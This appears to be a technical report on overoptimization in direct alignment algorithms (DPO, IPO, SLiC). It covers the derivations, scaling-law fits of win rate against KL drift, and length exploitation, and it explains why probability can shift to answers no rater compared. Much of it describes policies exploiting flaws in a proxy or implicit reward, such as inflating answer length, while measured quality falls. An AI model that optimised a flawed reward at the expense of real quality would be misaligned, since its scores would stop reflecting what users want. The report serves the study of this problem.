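# Overoptimization in direct preference optimization and other direct alignment algorithms

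## How a model is trained on comparisons without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms fine-tune a language model on pairs of compared answers. Each training example consists of a prompt, an answer that a rater preferred and an answer that the rater rejected. Earlier methods first used such pairs to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then trained the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of these algorithms, DPO. Two closely related algorithms are identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC).

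With this kind of training, a model's answers can get better at first and then get worse, even while the training loss keeps improving. Researchers call this decline overoptimization. They had already seen it in the older methods that DPO's mathematics comes from.

### The classical pipeline

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model to imitate good answers. They then freeze one copy of the resulting model, called the reference model π_ref, and keep training another copy, called the policy π. For a given prompt x, π(y) is the probability that the policy produces the answer y.

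Next comes the reward model. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, raters pick the better one, and developers fit a score r(y) to the choices. To connect scores with choices they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the chance that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ as

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

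where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean a coin toss, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance for the better answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting the reward model is then a classification problem. Writing y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)).

In the last stage the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the expected score. The usual objective has a penalty attached:

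maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref), with KL(π, π_ref) = E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Both averages E are taken over answers generated by the policy. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the policy to the reference model, the standard measure of drift, or how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. At a drift of zero, the two models are identical. At 5 nats, the policy's answers are, in geometric mean, about 150 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model. The penalty strength β sets how much each nat is penalized, so a smaller β permits more drift. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

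Training with PPO takes a lot of memory and time. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SLiC-HF* that PPO adds a reward network and a value network, each possibly as large as the policy, and that developers usually hold both in memory. Training also has to stop at every step to sample text.

### From the penalised objective to DPO

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. The two averages run over the same answers, so they merge into one, E[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

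E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].

The reward term can now move inside the logarithm. Define a new distribution

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where the sum runs over every possible answer and Z(x) is the normaliser that makes the probabilities add up to one. In these terms the quantity to minimise is KL(π, π_opt) − log Z(x). The second part does not depend on the policy. The first is never negative and equals zero only when π and π_opt coincide. So π_opt is the optimum: take each answer's reference probability, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale. The formula also makes plain how strongly β acts. At β = 1, one extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another by e, about 2.7. At β = 0.1 it multiplies them by e¹⁰, about 22,000.

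Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since the sum covers all possible texts. The trick in DPO is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z(x).

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) therefore appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is the chance of a human preference, written with nothing but probabilities from two language models. Put the policy under training in place of the unknown optimum, ask for the policy that makes the recorded preferences most likely, and the DPO loss follows:

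−log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ).

The implicit reward of an answer is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is positive when training has made the answer more likely and negative when training has made it less likely. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function differs from some implicit reward only by a term that depends only on the prompt. Such a term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

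A DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. The loss depends only on the gap between them, so both answers can become less likely while the loss falls, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops by a larger proportion. The weight on a pair is σ(−margin), so pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly count most. The DPO paper reports that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

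Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) extend the equivalence with RLHF to a family of losses in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. They show that the policy that globally minimises the direct loss is the one that solves the penalised objective for a reward function that globally minimises the matching reward-fitting loss. This result concerns global minima, and a training run with finite data and finitely many steps may not end near one. They also show that the restraint built into a direct loss acts on the answers in the dataset, whereas KL averages over the policy's own answers, and the two generally differ. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the shared optimum itself depends on a condition. Where the condition fails, some other policy has a lower DPO loss than the RLHF optimum does, and the two methods are optimising different things.

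### One loss with three shapes

The substitution does not depend on the logistic function. Tang and colleagues observe that reward fitting is ordinary binary classification, for which statisticians have many convex losses, and that each of these yields a direct alignment algorithm when the margin replaces the reward difference. The general loss is the average of g(margin) over the dataset, where g is the chosen convex loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same form for the three methods it compares.

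| Method | g(margin) | Type of loss | Where the loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(margin) | logistic | nowhere finite; it falls as the margin grows |
| IPO | (margin − 1)² | squared | at a margin of exactly 1 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − margin) | hinge | at any margin of 1 or more |

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that IPO solves the same KL-penalised problem with a different reward, the probability that an answer beats one drawn from the reference model. This reward lies between 0 and 1, and IPO's derivation does not need the Bradley–Terry model.

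Papers scale the IPO target differently, so a setting copied from one may need converting. *Explicit Preference Optimization* leaves the log-ratios unscaled and sets their target to 1/(2λ), where λ is the weight on the KL penalty. A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), multiplies the log-ratios by its penalty strength and sets the target to 1/2. Both losses have the same minimum as the squared loss in the table if β is twice the published number, so 0.05 in either paper corresponds to β = 0.1. The rest of this report uses a target margin of 1.

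In the original SLiC, Zhao and colleagues applied the hinge loss to raw log-probabilities without a reference model, so they did not need a second copy of the weights. They added a supervised loss on good answers to keep the policy near its starting point. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Liu and colleagues then normalised the probabilities by the reference model's, which gives the version in the table.

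### One pair by hand

Suppose the prompt is a forum post and the two answers are summaries of it. The reference model gives the preferred summary a probability of 0.001 and the rejected one 0.002. (Real probabilities for whole answers are far smaller, but the loss depends only on ratios.) After some training, the policy gives them 0.002 and 0.0005. The preferred summary is now twice as likely as before, so its log-ratio is log 2 = 0.693. The rejected one is a quarter as likely, so its log-ratio is log 0.25 = −1.386. The difference is 2.079, and the margin is β times that.

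| | Before training | After, with β = 0.1 | After, with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, preferred | 0 | 0.069 | 0.693 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −0.139 | −1.386 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.208 | 2.079 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.595 | 0.118 |
| IPO loss | 1 | 0.627 | 1.165 |
| SLiC loss | 1 | 0.792 | 0 |

The same change in probabilities produces a small margin at β = 0.1 and a large one at β = 1. At β = 0.1, all three losses can still fall a long way. The odds of the preferred summary against the rejected one have grown eightfold since training began, but they would have to grow 22,000-fold to reach a margin of 1. At β = 1, SLiC's loss is already zero, so the pair no longer affects training. IPO has overshot its target, so its loss is higher than before training began and the next update will shrink the margin. DPO continues to widen the margin, though with a weight of only σ(−2.079)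 = 0.11. The shapes of these losses affect how much a policy drifts at a given β.

### What happens with an explicit reward model

The original measurements of overoptimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study that used models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. As drift grew, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for PPO, where d is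 the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and so a later and higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies hardly beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion and peaked at almost the same drift. Adding a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score available at a given drift, though the team warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

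PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same number of nats can represent very different amounts of optimisation in different methods.

Gao and colleagues mostly blame the decline on answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the proxy will score length highly. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, and the proxy keeps rewarding them past the point where length helps. Simple random error in the proxy would not be enough to cause the decline, because under the usual assumptions about such noise the gold score should grow more slowly than the proxy score but not fall.

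*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much drift a dataset can support. In its theory, the best achievable gain grows like the square root of either the drift budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller, so a sensible budget grows only with the logarithm of the data. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Across datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score fitted the square-root-log curve closely (R² between 0.95 and 0.99). For the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

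### The puzzle

In RLHF, the policy keeps generating new answers for an imperfect reward model to score, until some of them exploit the model's errors. DPO has no separate reward model and trains the policy with a classification loss on a fixed list of answer pairs. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, the Google DeepMind paper behind IPO, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues identify two approximations in RLHF. The first is replacing comparisons with scores, and the second is relying on a reward model to score answers from outside its training data. They describe DPO as bypassing the second, which Gao's team hold mainly responsible for the decline. By that reasoning, DPO should avoid the decline.

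Early experiments with training directly on comparisons showed signs of problems. In the original DPO experiments on dialogue, win rates fell slightly late in training, and Rafailov and colleagues asked at the end of their 2023 paper whether this was reward overoptimization in a new setting. The same month, Zhao and colleagues reported a different problem with SLiC. When they trained directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, the loss fell as expected, but the policy's summaries kept getting longer without settling at a stable length. Training on ranked samples from their own fine-tuned model did converge, and they suspected that the problem came from answers in the human data that were unlike the model's own.

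Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that quality often starts to fall before the policy has seen the whole dataset once. This timing fits poorly with ordinary overfitting, in which a classifier memorises pairs it has seen many times.

With no separate reward model and no new samples, only the implicit reward can be overoptimized. It is computed from the policy's own probabilities and assigns a value to every possible answer, including the enormous number that no rater saw. An explicit reward model can be wrong about a strange answer without harm until the policy produces that answer, but when the implicit reward of a strange answer is too high, the policy is already too likely to produce it.

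## The rise and fall of quality in DPO, IPO and SLiC runs

The main evidence that direct alignment algorithms overoptimize comes from a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues. They trained the same models many times with different losses and penalty strengths, and recorded how quality changed as the models drifted from the reference model.

### The 2024 sweep

The team trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The training data were 92,000 pairs of summaries from TL;DR, a public dataset in which human raters compared short summaries of the same post. Each model first went through supervised fine-tuning on TL;DR. The team then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC at one of seven values of β, for one pass through the data (one epoch). Three sizes, three losses and seven values of β make 63 combinations.

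For each run, the team evaluated four intermediate checkpoints and the final model. The policy wrote summaries of 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each one with the summary in the dataset. They randomized the order of each pair because such judges are known to favour an answer for its position. A win rate of 50% means that the judge chose the policy's summaries as often as the dataset's.

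With all three losses, the win rate first rose with drift and then fell. The hump appears when one compares the final models of runs with different β, and it appears again inside single runs. Most runs with a small β had their best win rate after about a quarter of the epoch. From then on the drift kept growing and the win rate went down. At 128 pairs per update, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of them. These policies were therefore at their best very soon after training reached full strength. (With so few checkpoints per run, the true peak may lie somewhat earlier or later.)

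The 1B model drifted much further than the larger models at the same β, scored lower, and began to decline almost at once. The 6.9B model was the least prone to decline. With PPO, a larger reward model had delayed the peak, but a larger policy had not. In direct alignment, one network is both policy and reward model, so larger models may do better because they are better reward models.

IPO drifted less than DPO and SLiC at the same β, and its win rate fell less, hardly at all at 6.9B. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had predicted something like this when they proposed IPO, because DPO's loss sets no limit on the margin. That cannot be the whole explanation, since SLiC behaved much like DPO even though its hinge loss does not reward a margin above 1. Unlike IPO's loss, though, the hinge loss does not bring the margin back down if updates on other pairs carry it past 1.

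The hump appears in both directions of the KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against the square root of KL(π_ref, π), which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's. They estimated it from how much probability the preferred answers in held-out data had lost. This works approximately, because supervised fine-tuning had already trained the reference model to imitate such answers. The win rate rose at first as the preferred answers became less likely, and fell only later. So a drop in the probability of preferred answers does not by itself show that quality is falling, and some drop seems to accompany improvement. Training loss and ranking accuracy did not distinguish good checkpoints from bad ones either.

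### A formula for the hump

Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's PPO formula to direct alignment, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold score:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π, π_ref).

For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root, d, behaves roughly like a distance. The constant a raises the curve in proportion to d, and b sets how quickly the returns diminish.

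The peak lies where the slope is zero. Differentiating gives

R′(d) = a − b log d − b,

which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. The best distance is therefore

d_peak = exp(a/b − 1).

At d_peak, the bracket a − b log d equals b, so the height of the peak is b · d_peak. The curve returns to zero when a = b log d, at d = exp(a/b), which is e times d_peak. Since drift is the square of d, the drift in nats at that point is e², or about 7.4, times the drift at the peak.

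In an invented example, R is the gain in win rate over the reference model, in percentage points, and a sweep gives a = 11.93 and b = 5. Then a/b − 1 = 1.386 and d_peak = 4, so the gain peaks at 5 × 4 = 20 points, at a drift of 16 nats. It falls to zero at d = 10.9, or 118 nats. The table gives values for this curve and for a quadratic in d with the same peak.

| Drift (nats) | d | Gain, d(a − b log d) | Gain, quadratic in d |
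|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11.9 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 16.9 | 15.0 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| 16 | 4 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 32 | 5.66 | 18.5 | 16.6 |
| 64 | 8 | 12.3 | 0 |
| 118 | 10.9 | 0 | −39.0 |

The constants change only the scale of the curve, so every run that fits the formula has the same shape when plotted in units of d_peak and the peak's height. Stopping short of the best drift loses less of the gain than overshooting it by the same factor. A policy with half the best drift has 95% of the best gain, while one with twice the best drift has 92%. The difference grows further from the peak, with 85% of the gain at a quarter of the best drift and only 61% at four times the best drift.

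### How far to trust the formula

Rafailov and colleagues report that the formula had half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in the drift itself. A quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, did about as well as the formula. It returns to zero at twice the peak distance, or four times the peak drift, while the formula returns to zero at 7.4 times the peak drift.

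The two formulas are hard to tell apart near the peak. Between 4 and 32 nats, the gains in the table differ by less than 2 points, which is smaller than the standard error of about 3 points for a win rate near 50% on 256 prompts. At 64 nats, however, one formula gives a gain of 12 points over the reference model and the other gives none. The sweep is good evidence that quality rises and then falls, but much weaker evidence for how fast it falls after the peak. The factor of 7.4 comes from the choice of formula, so I would not plan a training run around it.

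The formula also sets R(0) = 0, which suits reward model scores, whose zero is arbitrary, but not win rates, because the reference model already wins some share of its comparisons before any drift. Rafailov and colleagues do not explain whether they subtracted that share, added a constant or fitted the raw win rates. Where the curve reaches zero, training has gained nothing if they subtracted the share, but the policy loses every comparison if they used raw win rates. Anyone who fits the curve to new runs should first measure the reference model's win rate, with the same prompts and the same judge, and subtract it.

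Each loss has seven final checkpoints at each model size, or 35 with the intermediate ones, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent. The team trained each configuration only once, for lack of compute, and gave no error bars. The formula also can't be used to predict where a new run will peak, because a and b have to come from a sweep. Aouad and colleagues point out that even for explicit reward models, Gao's team found no clean rule for how the constants change with the amount of preference data.

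### Length

Length is one feature that policies visibly over-learn. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained the 2.8B Pythia model with DPO on TL;DR and on HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant that Anthropic collected to train for helpfulness and harmlessness. In both datasets the preferred answers are slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in HH and 37.9 against 35.2 in TL;DR. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and they were longer at smaller values of β.

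The answers lengthen early in training. On HH with β = 0.1, they were almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's within the first 10% of an epoch, which is also when the win rate peaked. Over the rest of the two epochs, the drift and the length kept growing, but the win rate did not improve. The judge was GPT-4, which is known to favour long answers, and Park and colleagues suspect that this bias partly explains the early peak.

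Park and colleagues regressed the implicit reward on answer length to see where the preference for long answers comes from. Length explained little or none of the variance on the dataset's own answers, but 30% to 46% on answers sampled from the trained policy. They conclude that the implicit reward looks sound on the dataset but goes wrong outside it, much as an explicit reward model does.

Part of that correlation follows from how the implicit reward is calculated. Its log-ratio is a sum over the answer's tokens. On text sampled from the policy, each token adds, on average, the KL divergence at that token, which is never negative. Longer answers therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards even if training has taught the policy nothing about length. The doubling of answer length is stronger evidence that DPO amplifies a small bias in the data.

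Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar regression for each model size and checkpoint of their TL;DR sweep, again on the policies' own answers. Length explained much more for the 1B model than for the two larger ones, and more for policies with a small KL budget. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to move away from its reference, relies on the simplest features.

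Length is also a feature that one can penalise directly. Park and colleagues subtract α|y| from the reward in the penalised objective, where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and α is the price of a token. The derivation of DPO then goes through as before, and the loss becomes

−log σ( margin + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) ).

When the preferred answer is longer, the new term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. At the start of training the margin is zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.05, one of the values used on TL;DR, the weight is 0.38 if the preferred summary is 10 tokens longer than the rejected one and 0.62 if it is 10 tokens shorter.

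The penalty shortened the answers. At matched length, penalised runs with a small β had win rates up to about 20% higher on HH, and 15% higher on TL;DR, than unpenalised runs with β = 0.5. They had also drifted further, so length and drift are distinct. In the two-epoch HH run, the penalised policy's win rate improved steadily and finished above that of ordinary DPO, with less than 40% of the drift and little more than half the length.

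When Rafailov and colleagues applied the penalty to the 2.8B model over a range of drifts, the win rate still rose and then fell. The penalised models did better once the comparison corrected for length, but at low drift they did worse than ordinary DPO, and the team thought the penalty might even aggravate the decline. This rise and fall is compatible with the earlier HH result if the penalised HH run had not drifted far enough to pass its peak.

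The decline survives because the penalty removes the reward for only one feature, and the policy can still over-learn any other feature that tends to accompany preferred answers. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an explicit formula for whatever it is meant to control. Counting tokens is easy, but there is no such count for a confident tone, for example. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the fault is in the loss instead of the data, because DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length. Its modified loss gave answers 10% to 40% shorter with better performance.

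### Runs on newer models

Rafailov and colleagues also tested one model outside the Pythia family, Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained it on HH with DPO and SLiC, but not IPO, and saw the same trend across values of β.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the closest replication a year later. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, they trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on TL;DR for two epochs. They used a gold reward model both to label the training pairs and to judge the results, so both steps applied the same standard, whereas human raters and GPT-4 may apply different ones. They fitted the same formula to win rate against the square root of the drift. In results from three random seeds, DPO at β = 0.01 peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and again declined. Adding the length penalty did not prevent the decline.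 These controls make it unlikely that the rise and fall comes from GPT-4's particular preferences or from chance in a single run.

The same paper shows that results can still depend heavily on the judge. In a one-epoch test on HH, DPO with the length penalty had a slightly higher win rate than ordinary DPO when a reward model was the judge (83.9% against 81.8%), but a much lower one when GPT-4 was the judge (58.0% against 71.1%). A curve drawn with one judge could therefore peak in a different place from a curve drawn with the other.

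Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, fitted the formula to somewhat larger models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, but changed the meaning of d. Their loss is a hinge, like SLiC's, on the average log-probability per token, and it uses no reference model. To avoid the extra computation of a KL divergence, they let d stand for the average gap between preferred and rejected answers in the training batch. They varied the gap at which the hinge stops training on a pair, in six steps from 0 to 1. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of open-ended requests, rose and then fell. Wu and colleagues call the fit accurate but give no figure for its error. Their runs are further evidence that quality rises and then falls, but weaker evidence for the formula. If it fits about equally well with two such different quantities as d, it may be little more than a convenient shape with two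 adjustable constants.

A test from November 2026 used a much stronger judge. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on HH with values of β from 0.001 to 0.5, and GPT-5.2 compared the results with the reference model's answers. DPO's win rate rose with drift, peaked and fell, while its accuracy on held-out comparisons kept improving. (Their reinforcement learning run did not decline over the range they tested.)

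The fall in quality can be small. In the DPO run that He and colleagues used to compare training costs, the win rate peaked at 84.7% and finished at 84.4%. With 1,000 test answers, the standard error is about 1 point, so the 0.3-point drop is within sampling error. Another of their DPO models had a win rate of 84.9% at a drift of about 17 nats. A well-chosen β can evidently keep a one-epoch run close to its peak.

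Quality is more likely to fall in longer runs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes four-epoch DPO runs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR. By the second epoch, the win rate against the starting model was well below 50%, so the judge preferred the starting model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that quality rose over the first few epochs and then dropped markedly for every base model in its experiments.

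Quality has risen and then fallen across four model families, several datasets and several judges, but the timing of the peak has varied. The best checkpoint came within the first 10% of an epoch in Park and colleagues' HH run, at about a quarter of an epoch in low-β Pythia runs, and only after several epochs in some of the 2026 experiments. These set-ups differ in β, data, model and training method, so the best stopping time in one is a poor guide to another. The decline became milder with model size in the Pythia sweep, but none of the models tested had more than 9 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether that trend continues in models many times larger.

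## Why the training loss lets probability move to answers nobody compared

DPO, IPO and SLiC compute their loss from the margin alone, so training controls how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, but not their combined probability. When both become less likely, the probability they lose moves to answers that no rater compared.

### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A rater compared the first two and preferred the first. The table shows two policies that fit this comparison equally well.

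| | First (preferred) | Second (rejected) | Third (not compared) | Difference in log-ratios | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.386 | 0.154 |
| Policy B | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 1.386 | 1.165 |

Both policies make the first answer four times as likely as the second. The margin is 1.386β for both, so any loss computed from margins is also the same for both. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss is 0.626, the IPO loss is 0.742 and the SLiC loss is 0.861. But policy A gives the third answer as often as the reference model did, while policy B gives it 90% of the time and has drifted more than seven times as far from the reference model.

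Under policy A, the third answer has an implicit reward of 0, between 0.47β for the preferred answer and −0.92β for the rejected one. Under policy B, the third answer has an implicit reward of 1.50β and the preferred answer has −1.61β. Policy B's implicit reward therefore ranks an answer that nobody judged far above the one the rater preferred, although the comparison contains no information about whether the third answer is good.

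The KL penalty in the RLHF objective would distinguish the two policies because it also covers the third answer, which DPO's loss leaves out. Training a separate reward model doesn't determine the third answer's score either. But once the scores are fixed, the penalised objective has a single best policy, and reinforcement learning applies the penalty to whatever answers the policy generates.

### The null-space proposition

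Rafailov and colleagues put the same point in general terms. They describe the policy by a vector f with one log-ratio, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), for every possible combination of prompt and answer. Each comparison is a vector q with +1 at the preferred answer, −1 at the rejected answer and 0 everywhere else, so its margin is β(q·f). If the comparison vectors are the rows of a matrix Q, adding any vector u with Qu = 0 to f leaves every margin unchanged. These vectors make up the null space of Q, which is enormous because possible answers vastly outnumber comparisons.

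Their proposition, adapted from earlier work by Hejna and colleagues, assumes that the null space contains some nonzero change involving only compared answers, and that every prompt has at least one answer outside the data. Under these conditions, the loss has infinitely many minima that put probability on answers outside the data. The proof starts from one minimum and adds a change from the null space that makes some compared answer less likely. It then adjusts the probabilities of answers outside the data until each prompt's probabilities sum to one again. This adjustment doesn't change the loss because those answers do not appear in it.

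For text, the second condition practically always holds. Rafailov and colleagues consider the first condition harder to meet and illustrate it with contradictory labels, where two raters prefer different answers. But a single pair of answers is enough to meet it, because lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount doesn't change their difference. For example, both compared answers are eight times less likely under policy B than under policy A.

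Contradictory labels matter because they give DPO a finite optimum. With one label in each direction, DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of zero, but with a single label the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. For the contradictory case, the paper lists (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as two policies that minimise the loss. The second is a minimum only as a limit, because the log-ratios of the first two answers are undefined when their probabilities are zero. But if the reference model makes those two answers equally likely, a policy such as (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) has exactly the minimal loss.

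Comparing more answers to the same prompt removes some of this freedom, and how much depends on the data's coverage. Adding more prompts with one pair each does not, because each new pair fixes only the difference between its two answers and leaves their common level free.

### Margins without a limit

DPO also has a weakness in how it treats the compared answers themselves, because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows on a pair where one answer always wins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the penalty strength β cannot prevent this. The Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap between the two rewards for such a pair, so the optimal policy gives the losing answer zero probability at every β. In a real run, β affects how fast the policy moves toward that optimum but does not change the optimum.

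Raters are rarely unanimous, but a small sample of their labels can easily look that way. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the first of two answers. With unlimited labels, DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. With a single label, the recorded preference is 100% one way or the other, and the best margin is infinite. IPO's squared loss is lowest at a margin of 0.6 with unlimited labels and at 1 with a single label, so label noise can shift its best margin only by a limited amount.

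Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also explain why RLHF may be less affected by one-sided labels. The ideal reward gap is infinite in RLHF too, but developers regularise their reward models, which in practice underfit the labels. The resulting moderate rewards keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

IPO only partly fixes this because it limits the difference between the two log-ratios but not their common level. It therefore doesn't distinguish policy A from policy B any better than DPO does.

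### Does training actually use this freedom?

Bad minima would not matter if training never approached them. In the three-answer example, suppose each answer had its own adjustable score, or logit, and training started from the reference model. A gradient step on the pair would raise the first answer's logit, lower the second's by the same amount and leave the third's unchanged. By the time the first answer was four times as likely as the second, the policy would be about (0.67, 0.17, 0.17), close to policy A, and the third answer would have lost a little probability.

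A language model computes the probabilities of all answers from the same parameters, rather than from a separate logit for each, so an update meant for two answers also changes the probabilities of others. Rafailov and colleagues tested this effect in a toy problem small enough to compute the probability of every possible output. The model makes three choices in a row, each among three actions, which gives a tree with 27 possible paths. They first trained a recurrent neural network to imitate three of the paths, then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC on a single preference between two of those three, at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

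All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the comparison, often concentrating it on a few. The probability of the compared paths, including the preferred one, could shrink considerably. The trends were similar at all three values of β. The results also varied a lot between repetitions. In one DPO run the preferred path kept much of its probability, while three further runs distributed the probability differently. Runs would be expected to vary this way if the loss has many equally good solutions and the one a run reaches depends on chance.

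Rafailov and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the shortage of data, so their experiment does not measure how much probability moves to uncompared answers in a real language model. It does show that ordinary gradient training can reach solutions that put probability on those answers, and that IPO's finite target and SLiC's flat hinge do not prevent this.

### Why some fall in likelihood is expected

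In language models, the most visible sign of this movement is that preferred answers become less likely. Several groups, including Pal and colleagues (2024), who proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive, reported that DPO lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same drop on held-out test pairs, so it is not confined to the training data.

Some of it is a natural consequence of moving away from the reference model, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argued in *From r to Q* (2024). If supervised fine-tuning has taught the reference model to imitate the preferred answers well,

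average of log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) ≈ −KL(π_ref, π).

The average on the left therefore starts at zero and has to fall as the policy changes. As it fell in the Pythia sweep, win rates first rose and then declined. Rafailov and colleagues conclude from this that falling likelihoods are necessary for improvement.

The argument depends on how closely the reference model imitates the preferred answers. If both answers in each pair are sampled from the reference model, the preferred ones are a selection of its better answers, and a policy could make them all more likely, as Policy A does in the three-answer example. Evidence from real training fits this dependence. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) confirms an earlier finding that preferred answers lose more probability during DPO after longer supervised fine-tuning.

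But the KL argument says nothing about where the probability goes, and that is what decides whether the policy gets better or worse.

### When the probability goes to the opposite answer

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the drop in the probability of preferred answers. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

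In their simplest experiment, each DPO run used one randomly chosen prompt and single-token answers. The prompt was a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The team trained three models this way, after one epoch of supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
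|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another spelling of "No", but also "Yes" |
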